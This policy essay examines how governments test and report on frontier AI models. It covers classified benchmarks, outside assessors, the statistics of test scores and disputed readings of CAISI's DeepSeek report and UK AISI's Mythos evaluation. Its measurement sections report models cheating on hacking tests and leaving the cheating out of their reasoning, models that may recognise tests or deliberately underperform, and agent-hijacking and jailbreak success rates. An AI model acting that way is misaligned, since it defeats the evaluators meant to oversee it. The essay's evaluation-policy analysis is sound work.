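The first argument against secrecy is that testers can make ordinary mistakes. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows that many small choices affect a score. The centre ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its users. On mathematics it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. The centre warned that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and token limits. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's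 published results to rule out a faulty set-up.

Anyone who doubts one of these choices can download GLM-5.2 and rerun the eight of the report's nine ability tests that are public. Only a small group with security clearance can rerun the NSA's benchmark. If the agency's testers set the token limit too low, a dangerous model could score below the threshold, and the mistake might go unnoticed until after an attack.

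If test results are classified, the developer's engineers best placed to spot a faulty test or fix a flaw that testing found may not be allowed to read them. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a commentator who pointed out that most staff at AI companies have no clearance and called it "egregious" to classify how the system works.

Withholding results also makes capture and politicisation harder to detect. Critics cannot check for capture by comparing how many problems an evaluator reports in different companies' models, and officials who delay or soften a report run little risk if nobody knows it exists. Publication made a late edit to the GLM-5.2 report visible. The report is dated 8 July, the day NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives for the end of the assessment, but it quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so somebody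 edited it after the assessment ended. That edit only updated the market value, but outsiders would not know if a classified report had been edited.

The order's division of labour makes these risks worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The order does involve the Treasury and CISA in designing the benchmark, but neither agency has a vote on which models meet the standard.

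### Senator Budd's request

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June. His letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) supports the NSA's new role and accepts that adversaries could steal the technology or sabotage models. He argues that American companies benefit when CAISI publishes its findings, because researchers and test-makers learn from the results and businesses learn which Chinese models to avoid. He asks the administration to let CAISI continue its work alongside the other agencies and to publish its research "to the extent possible".

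That phrase leaves the decision with the people who had ordered the halt, and the letter sets no deadline. The GLM-5.2 report came out three weeks later and met the part of the request about Chinese models, though there is no evidence that the letter prompted it. The letter still matters because it shows that a senator from the president's party, who wants both innovation and a strong NSA, saw a drawback to withholding results.

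### Outside assessors with clearances

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed a way to check the benchmark without making it public. Under the proposal, by Mingyan Liu, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. The government pays for these centres, but universities, non-profits or companies run them. The proposal names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers because their agreements restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services that private assessors have examined.

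Liu also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A bank or hospital now can't tell whether it qualifies for early access, or why a competitor got it. Publishing the criteria would cost little and reveal nothing about the tests.

The proposal acknowledges that putting an assessor between the developer and the government would take extra time and resources, but says this is manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Defense Department. The delay would depend on what the centres assessed, which the proposal does not make entirely clear. If they repeated the tests on every model, they would use up part of a 30-day window that David Sacks, then a White House adviser, had welcomed because it would not delay releases. If they instead examined the benchmark before the NSA used it, they would not delay any model. This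 second option is more practical and would catch faulty tasks and badly chosen limits, but not a wrong decision about a particular model.

Independence is a harder problem. Such a centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that sponsors it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The relationship is supposed to let the centre give objective advice, but it also means the centre depends on its sponsor for work. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors. The NSA also sponsors one of the four candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Although these assessors would be well protected from the AI industry, the agency they were checking could easily influence them.

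A different sponsor would help. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre of the same kind under the Commerce Department, which would evaluate models and could compete with industry for staff. The centre would have less reason to please the NSA, but it would take years to build and answer to a department with its own interest in promoting American AI.

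### Publishing part of the result

Governments can disclose test results in part, and three ways of doing so are already used in AI testing or in oversight of other secret work.

| Form | What the public learns | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted report | The main finding, without details that help attackers | Outsiders, in part | Officials choose the cuts |
| Published method, private test items | What the test measures, how scoring works, and the scores | Outsiders can judge the method but not the items | Faulty questions stay hidden |
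| Briefing to legislators or auditors | Little, unless they publish a summary | A few people with clearances | They may lack the skill, or the freedom to speak |

Redacted reports are most useful to people who have to protect themselves. By reporting that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, UK AISI warned banks and hospitals without showing anyone how to repeat the attack. But officials may cut embarrassing material along with dangerous material. They could reduce that risk by setting categories of permitted cuts in advance and stating which category applies to each cut. If the danger comes from a flaw that the developer can fix, the evaluator can also publish the full finding after the fix, as security researchers commonly do.

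CAISI's GLM-5.2 report is a good example of how to publish a test's method while keeping its items private. It explains that one test of safeguards consists of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, and that testers tried each model with the best of 30 public jailbreaks, but it doesn't print the requests. The report also uses public tests, which outsiders can rerun. If their scores match CAISI's, they have some reason to trust its private results. The NSA could do the same by running a few public benchmarks alongside its classified one and publishing those scores.

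Briefings suit material that is too sensitive for either. The halt on CAISI's reports didn't apply to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress and is outside the president's control, so it could still report on American models. In November 2026 the GAO reported that its investigators had developed detailed plans for terrorist attacks with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the chatbots' safeguards (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*).

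That investigation tested products already on sale, so it cannot replace CAISI's work on unreleased models. It also did not examine the NSA's benchmark. Congress could ask the GAO to examine the benchmark and publish an unclassified summary. The GAO would need staff with security clearances who understand AI testing, and intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits.

None of these would reveal a report that officials had withheld before anyone outside knew of it, but a public register of tests would. The evaluator would list each completed test with the model's name, the date and the general subject, but not the result, much as medical researchers register a trial before they know the results. Legislators could then ask for a particular missing report, and the government would have to give a reason for withholding it. For an unreleased model, the entry could wait until launch to avoid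 revealing the developer's plans.

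## What a test result does and does not show

A published result helps only if readers draw the right conclusion from it. Evaluators produce a score on particular tasks, while ministers and the public want to know whether a model is safe and what to do about it. Getting from the score to a decision takes four inferences, and each depends on something the score alone can't establish.

### From score to policy

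Suppose an evaluator lets a model try 50 times to break into a test network, and it fails every time.

| Inference | Conclusion in the example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Score to ability | The model can't break into such networks | The testers drew out its full ability, the tasks were sound, and 50 attempts were enough |
| Ability to risk | Criminals won't break into real networks with it | Real networks and real criminals resemble those in the test |
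| Risk to verdict | The model is safe | The remaining risk is acceptable, and the tests covered every serious danger |
| Verdict to policy | The government needn't restrict it | No restriction would be worth its cost, and the developer releases the model that the evaluator tested |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to define the ability they want to measure before they run a test, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. If a model answers graduate-level science questions correctly, the result shows that it can answer such questions, but not that it can do research.

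A test of a model's abilities can overstate or understate the risk it poses. Many test networks have no defenders, while real networks usually do, so a success in the test may make the model look more dangerous than it is. A test of the model working alone may understate the danger, because a criminal can take over when the model gets stuck. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a British government account of trying out frontier models in cyber defence, warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

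No test can settle how much risk is acceptable. Two ministers could accept the same estimate of the danger and still disagree about whether to call the model safe. A safety verdict also covers only the dangers that somebody tested for. A hacking test, for example, provides no information about biological weapons.

Even when a test correctly shows whether a model is dangerous, the government still has to decide what to do about it. Holding back a dangerous model achieves little if an equally capable one is free to download, although a short delay might give hospitals and banks time to fix their software. An easy precaution may be worth taking even with a model that is probably harmless.

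### Fifty failures

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task at least some of the time. A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability, that it failed by chance, or that the testers gave it poor instructions.

Luck alone can produce a long run of failures. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 0.99^50 ≈ 60 per cent chance of failing all 50 attempts. The highest success rate *p* that is still reasonably plausible after 50 failures is the one for which (1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05. This gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians often use a shortcut, 3 divided by the number of attempts, which gives 6 per cent.

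Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to succeed 1 per cent of the time or never. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 60.5 per cent chance of failing 50 times in a row, so 50 failures lower the probability that the model can do the task only from 50 per cent to about 38 per cent (0.605/1.605).

A success rate of 1 per cent matters once many people have the model. If 10,000 people each try once, about 100 will succeed. A single user who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Even a rate of one in 10,000, which a test of 50 attempts would almost never reveal, would produce about 100 successes in a million attempts. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 0.1 per cent.

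These figures overstate the danger where a failed attempt prevents or delays the next one. A burglar who sets off an alarm may not get a second attempt, and a failed laboratory experiment can waste weeks. The figures are most accurate where the user can easily try again and tell whether an attempt has worked, as with many software exploits.

It also matters whether the evaluator made 50 attempts at one task or one attempt at each of 50 tasks. In February 2026, NIST's *New Report* announced the agency's statistical guide, which distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on similar questions outside it. Executive Gov, a news site for government contractors, explains that the two can differ and need different calculations. Repeating the same 50 questions measures accuracy on those questions more precisely, but evaluators need new questions to learn how well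 the model would handle others.

### Faults in the score itself

More attempts don't help if the testers use a poor set-up. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests. The best model scored 5 per cent on the tests for finding buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, then gave models a debugger, a way to run code, room to reason at length and several attempts. The top score rose to 100 per cent. Anyone who read only the first result would have concluded that language models were almost useless for this work.

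Elicitation can also inflate a score. If testers keep adjusting their instructions until the model does well on a particular set of questions, those instructions may not work on other questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to record each change and its effect, so that readers can judge whether the final test was fair.

The test itself can contain errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) checked part of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. It found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions it examined, compared with an estimated 6.5 per cent for the whole test. Wrong answer keys limit how high a capable model can score. If 20 keys out of 100 are wrong, a model that knows every answer will score about 80, and a government that had set its warning threshold at 85 would get no warning.

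A model can also reach the right answer by cheating. In UK AISI's hacking tests, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it checked took shortcuts or forbidden actions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's cheating rate as 14.1 per cent. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. UK AISI also found that the models often left the cheating out of their written reasoning, so testers can't rely on a model's own account.

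For measurement purposes, NIST counts any solution that defeats the evaluator's intention as cheating, even if the model broke no explicit rule. In the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, some agents searched the code's history and found information about its later state. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15 per cent. Such loopholes make comparisons unfair. If two models can each solve 60 tasks without cheating, and one looks up the answers to ten more, that model scores 70 and the other scores 60.

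Reading a few transcripts may not reveal cheating. If one transcript in 100 contains it, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 60 per cent of the time. CAISI therefore built an AI tool to search its past transcripts. Once testers find a loophole, they should close it and run the task again, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly.

### Ratios and averages

In May 2025 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 helped people write plans for acquiring biological weapons, and reported that it improved their results 2.53 times. The average score rose from about 25 per cent without the model to 63 per cent with it. Anthropic gave both scores, but the ratio is easier to repeat without them, and a rise from 1 to 2.5 per cent would give nearly the same ratio. The starting score also limits how large the ratio can be. If people score 25 per cent without AI, a perfect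 score is only a fourfold improvement, so a threshold set at fivefold could never be reached.

An average can hide rare failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and variants. Among all 18 models, the gap between what a model could get right in four tries and what it got right consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

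The Google researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, so both the failure rate and the gap are probably larger than they would be for easy questions in general. But single-try accuracy would still not have shown the inconsistency.

The purpose of a test determines whether the best or the worst performance matters. An attacker needs only one success, so a test of dangerous ability should use the best of many attempts. A safeguard has to work every time, and a model that refuses 97 per cent of dangerous requests still answers three in every 100. Consistency also matters to a business that wants a model to do a long job unsupervised. A model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time has only a 54 per cent chance of completing 20 independent steps without a mistake.

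### "No significant difference" in the laboratory

The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology shows that a sound result can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

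The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Neither group received instructions for the experiments, and participants had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

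The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. "No significant difference" here means that the result is compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

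The trial was less sensitive than its designers intended because so few people succeeded. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

Other measures suggest that AI did help somewhat. People with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.059, where the usual threshold is 0.05). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant. Hong and colleagues conclude that AI improved performance in cell culture, which is a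 little stronger than their main analysis supports. They compared several tasks, and excluding people who dropped out can upset the balance that random assignment creates. However, the AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner on average, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks, more people completed the step with AI than without.

After the trial, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimated multiplier was 1.32. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeeded without AI, that would mean about two more successes for every 100 novices.

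The evidence favours a modest benefit from AI and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for these people and these models. Neither "AI doesn't help" nor "AI makes novices 40 per cent more successful" is a fair summary. Skilled users might get more help. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture to it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

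The models were also old by the time the results came out in February 2026, about eight months after the trial began. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available in the last weeks of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. That estimate doesn't measure what novices achieve in a laboratory, so doubling the trial's result would not bring it up to date. But anyone who cites the trial as reassurance about the models of late 2026 needs separate evidence that the newer models help no more than the old ones.

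### When a model recognises the test

Some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Their written reasoning may, for instance, describe a scenario as artificial. This does not undermine the test if the model would behave the same way anyway, but if it behaves better because it detects a test, a clean result is much weaker evidence that it will behave well in ordinary use.

Suppose a model would take a forbidden action in 10 per cent of real cases, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves well in all of those. It will then misbehave in only 2 per cent of tests, and has a 36 per cent chance of passing 50 tests in a row. If it couldn't recognise tests, that chance would be 0.5 per cent. Running more tests can fix the problem of a small sample, but it doesn't help if the model recognises every test, because a thousand clean results are then no better evidence of how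 it behaves in real use than 50.

A model that recognises a test of dangerous ability might deliberately do badly on it. This would make a low score even weaker evidence of inability than it already is, though a high score would still be good evidence of ability.

Evaluators can make their tests more like ordinary use, and compare cases where a model mentioned a possible test with cases where it didn't. Neither method is complete, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. This difficulty led UK AISI and Anthropic to disagree about why newer models behaved better. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has asked NIST to support better methods for dealing with the problem.

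### "Tested by" and "approved by"

Developers can give the impression of government approval without saying anything false. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said its own assessment had kept the model in a lower risk category. It added that UK AISI had completed pre-deployment tests and shared the results with its American counterpart, but the announcement didn't include the institute's findings.

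When Anthropic announced an upgraded version that October, it mentioned joint testing by the British and American institutes. In the next sentence, it gave its own conclusion that its existing safety standard was still appropriate. A hurried reader could easily have attributed that conclusion to the institutes. In their report the following month, the institutes described their findings as preliminary because they had worked with limited time and resources.

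In June 2026, Anthropic claimed that it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable. CAISI had no power to approve models, though an official may well have told the company that there was no objection. The Commerce Department restricted Fable the same month.

The phrase "tested by government" would be evidence of a model's safety only if dangerous models were less likely to be described this way, and at present they aren't. UK AISI described GPT-5.5 as "one of the strongest models we have tested on our cyber tasks". That result is as much a reason for concern as for praise, yet OpenAI could truthfully say that a government had tested the model.

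A government test can make a model safer if the developer fixes the flaws that testers report. To judge whether this happened, a customer needs to know what the testers examined, what they found and what the developer changed. Governments could require developers to disclose this whenever they mention a test. American law already requires a prospectus for new shares to state that the Securities and Exchange Commission has neither approved nor disapproved them, and makes it illegal to tell a buyer otherwise. Testing agreements could require developers to make a similar statement about their AI models.

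### How to report a result

Governments have begun to agree on what an evaluation report should contain. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), lists the minimum that evaluators should report: the purpose of the test and the use it concerns, the method, the model version and settings, the uncertainty of the result, and any conflict of interest.

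Conflicts of interest can be worth knowing about even when nobody has done anything wrong. Hong and colleagues disclose that their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the three developers whose models they tested. The forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

The Canadian institute also wants almost every evaluation to include confidence intervals. A model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74 to 89 per cent. If another scores 87, the two intervals overlap, and the second model may be no better than the first. When both models have answered the same questions, evaluators can learn more by counting the questions that only one model got right, which sometimes reveals a real difference that the separate intervals obscure.

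NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in January 2026, covers the analysis and reporting of results as well as the tests themselves. Under the draft, evaluators should qualify their claims and avoid generalising too far, according to Executive Gov. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responds with findings about the reliability of AI agents. Reporting consistency alongside average performance would address the problem Kelly and colleagues identified.

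For the failed break-in at the start of this section, a good report might read: "This version of the model did not break into the test network in 50 attempts with the tools listed below. The result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 6 per cent under the same conditions. The network had no active defenders. We did not test whether people could succeed with the model's help, and we have not judged whether the model is safe to release." The report could also give a date and list changes that would require a new test, such as better tools or further training, to make it harder to misapply the result to a later model.

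NIST's November 2026 draft guidance on studies of how much AI helps people is still open for comment, so researchers can influence the final version. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests three further requirements to ask for. Researchers should run a pilot large enough to show how often novices succeed without AI, because overestimating that rate left the trial too small. They should record partial progress, which revealed differences that the final success rates didn't. They should also report the number of successes in each group next to every ratio.

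## Government findings that were read in opposing ways

Readers can draw opposite conclusions from a government test even when its numbers are public and undisputed. This happened with CAISI's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, UK AISI's 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, and official tests of face recognition in the United States and Britain.

### What CAISI found about DeepSeek

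On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The DeepSeek models and gpt-oss are open-weight, while the other three American models are available only as online services.

The official announcement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, said that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. The figure comes from tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants an instruction in material that the agent will read, such as an email, and hopes that the agent will obey it instead of the user. CAISI adapted the tests from AgentDojo, a public framework by researchers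 at ETH Zurich. As NIST explains, AgentDojo gives agents simulated tools in settings such as an office and a bank. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the rates at which the models tried to carry out three planted instructions:

| Planted instruction | DeepSeek R1-0528 | GPT-5 and Opus 4, average | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal login credentials | 37% | 4% | 27% |
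| Send phishing emails | 48% | 3% | 48% |
| Download or run malware | 49% | 4% | 28% |
| Mean of the three | 44.7% | 3.7% | 34.3% |

The announcement's figure of about 12 comes from dividing 44.7 by 3.7. gpt-oss, an American model, was about nine times as likely as GPT-5 and Opus 4 to obey a hijacker, and R1-0528 was only 1.3 times as likely as gpt-oss. Most of the twelvefold gap therefore also exists between gpt-oss and the other two American models.

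The announcement was accurate because it specified frontier models. MeriTalk dropped the word "frontier" and compared DeepSeek with "evaluated U.S. models". If gpt-oss counted equally with GPT-5 and Opus 4, the multiple would fall from 12 to about three. The right comparison depends on what a buyer could use instead. A company choosing between DeepSeek and GPT-5 should care about the factor of 12. A hospital that has to keep patient records on its own computers can't use GPT-5, so it would be choosing between DeepSeek and a model like gpt-oss.

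The jailbreak result is harder to attribute to the difference between open and closed models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. CAISI reported that gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, did not assist with most of the requests, unlike DeepSeek's models. Resistance to jailbreaks matters to a business that offers a chatbot to the public, but it matters less for stopping a determined criminal. CAISI noted in its 2026 report on GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well these resist jailbreaks.

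The announcement's heading said that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but CAISI had compared only one pair. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* explains that CAISI matched V3.1 with a smaller American model, GPT-5-mini, to compare models of the same class. GPT-5-mini performed at a similar level for 35 per cent less on average. MeriTalk reversed the comparison and wrote that DeepSeek cost 35 per cent more, but the correct figure is about 54 per cent (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54). DeepSeek's list prices were lower, but *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) says that retries and tool calls cancelled out the saving.

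The fourth headline figure was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI had asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. Ticong gives V3.1's rate as 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. By these figures, V3.1's rate was about twice that of the American models in English and at least four times as high in Chinese. An English-speaking user would see a difference of two or three percentage points, which is smaller than "four times" makes it sound.

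### How officials, supporters and critics used the report

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in the announcement that the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The report was more cautious, describing its results as preliminary and its measurements as having known limitations. MeriTalk quotes its statement that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model". But Lutnick's national security warning had a basis in the report, which also said that wider use of DeepSeek's models might pose a risk to US national security.

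The scores support "trailing far behind" for only some skills. GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and V3.1 solved 40 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0 per cent and the best American model 90.2. V3.1 also beat Opus 4 on both mathematics contests in the table that CAISI published two months later, by 86.2 to 82.2 and by 77.6 to 66.7. The announcement listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, but also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

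CAISI tested models from one Chinese developer, so its results don't cover French or South Korean models. Lutnick publicly overstated the finding when he extended it to "foreign AI", which is a mild case of politicisation. No public evidence suggests that the department changed the tests or the scores. In a later post about hijacking, NIST left out the multiple and wrote only that DeepSeek's models "remain more vulnerable than leading U.S. models".

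The report was immediately useful to politicians who already wanted to restrict DeepSeek. In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, Republican congressman Darin LaHood hopes it will win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy, told Axios that the evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings and that the problem was "like Huawei on steroids". The security findings do support caution about giving a DeepSeek agent access to government email. The Huawei comparison goes further, because governments restricted Huawei's equipment mainly out of fear that China could use it to spy. CAISI's hijacking test measured how easily an outsider could misdirect a model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, such a result isn't evidence of a hidden backdoor or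 of the developer's intent.

The most detailed criticism is Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, which calls the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford discloses that he has an interest in the reputation of open models, because he builds and distributes AI models without safeguards. He is right that the report contains no evidence of spyware, and that a model running on a user's own computer doesn't send data to China. But an agent running locally can still be hijacked and, if it has access to the user's email, made to send a password to a thief.

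Hartford also complains that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models. CAISI did include gpt-oss, but not Llama or Mistral, two other well-known families of open models. The hijacking rates for gpt-oss support his broader argument that some of DeepSeek's weaknesses are common among open models.

His complaint that CAISI looked only for Chinese bias is fair, since CAISI didn't test whether American models favour American positions. Later research suggests that a Chinese slant needn't come from a Chinese developer. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, and that a study in *Nature* found Chinese state media in AI training data.

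The data support a narrower conclusion than either side drew. In late 2025, an agent built on DeepSeek was much more likely to be hijacked than one built on GPT-5 or Opus 4, and somewhat more likely than one built on gpt-oss. DeepSeek was well behind in hacking and software engineering, but close in general knowledge.

### The later reports on Chinese models

CAISI's next reports make it easier to judge whether the DeepSeek evaluation was a hit piece. In December 2025 it published a short report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. That description was ungenerous, since Kimi scored 50.5 per cent on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, compared with V3.1's 36.7, and 93.1 per cent on one mathematics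 contest, above GPT-5's 91.8. The Cybench score, however, did not improve.

In the censorship test, Kimi's answers varied with the language of the question. It agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warned against taking the difference between V3.1's 12 per cent and Kimi's 26 per cent as evidence that Chinese models were becoming more censored, because it had expanded the set of questions between the two tests.

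The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, reversed the finding on cost. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met its criteria for similar ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. An agency that only wanted to discredit DeepSeek would have had little reason to publish this. The earlier 35 per cent figure described one pair of models in 2025 and quickly went out of date.

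CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about how far V4 Pro was behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the lag at eight months. It had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick ones where the model did badly. They also included private tests that DeepSeek was less likely to have trained on.

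Even so, the eight months are an average across five subjects, which CAISI weighted equally. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60, but V4 Pro was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests. The average therefore overstates V4 Pro's lag for someone choosing a model to solve equations. It understates the lag for someone worried about cyber attacks, because V4 Pro's estimated score on hacking puzzles was less than half of GPT-5.5's.

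By July 2026, hijacking was no longer a weakness of every leading Chinese model. CAISI reported that none of the 31 public hijacking attacks it tried worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model also held out longer than other open models against attacks that an automated system had tailored to it, though not as long as the closed American models. CAISI had changed its hijacking test since 2025, so these rates can't be compared with the earlier ones, but the result is good evidence that a model's country of origin doesn't determine how easy it is to hijack.

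### Mythos and the undefended network

UK AISI published its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview without a minister's statement and described the evaluation's limits in the same post as the results. Readers still disagreed about the results. The model had taken over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, but UK AISI had told it to attack and given it access to the network, which had no active defenders.

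In one example of the alarmed coverage, BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve* said the findings suggested a level of ability that demanded "immediate attention" from security teams worldwide. The headline implies that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve any of UK AISI's expert-level tasks, but the institute had written only that no model could do so before April 2025, a year earlier.

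On the other side, Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, thought "the jury is still out" on whether the model was the threat that Anthropic claimed. He stressed that UK AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* also found the results less dramatic than the hype. It discussed the apprentice-level tasks, of which the model completed more than 85 per cent. But easy tasks are a poor way to compare strong models, because several models can score near the top.

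The attempts on the simulated network help explain the disagreement. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts. Three attempts reached all 32, so the other seven must have averaged (10 × 22 − 3 × 32) ÷ 7 ≈ 18 steps, only about two more than Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16. But no earlier model had ever completed all 32 steps. Since an attacker can often try again, the three successes matter more for judging the danger than the seven failures.

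The sceptics were right that a success against an undefended network doesn't show what would happen against a defended one, but some of them treated this open question as reassurance. UK AISI drew a more useful conclusion. Because many organisations have weak security, it recommended regular software updates, tighter access controls and better logging. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* covered both sides of the result briefly, putting the three successes and the lack of defenders next to each other in its opening summary.

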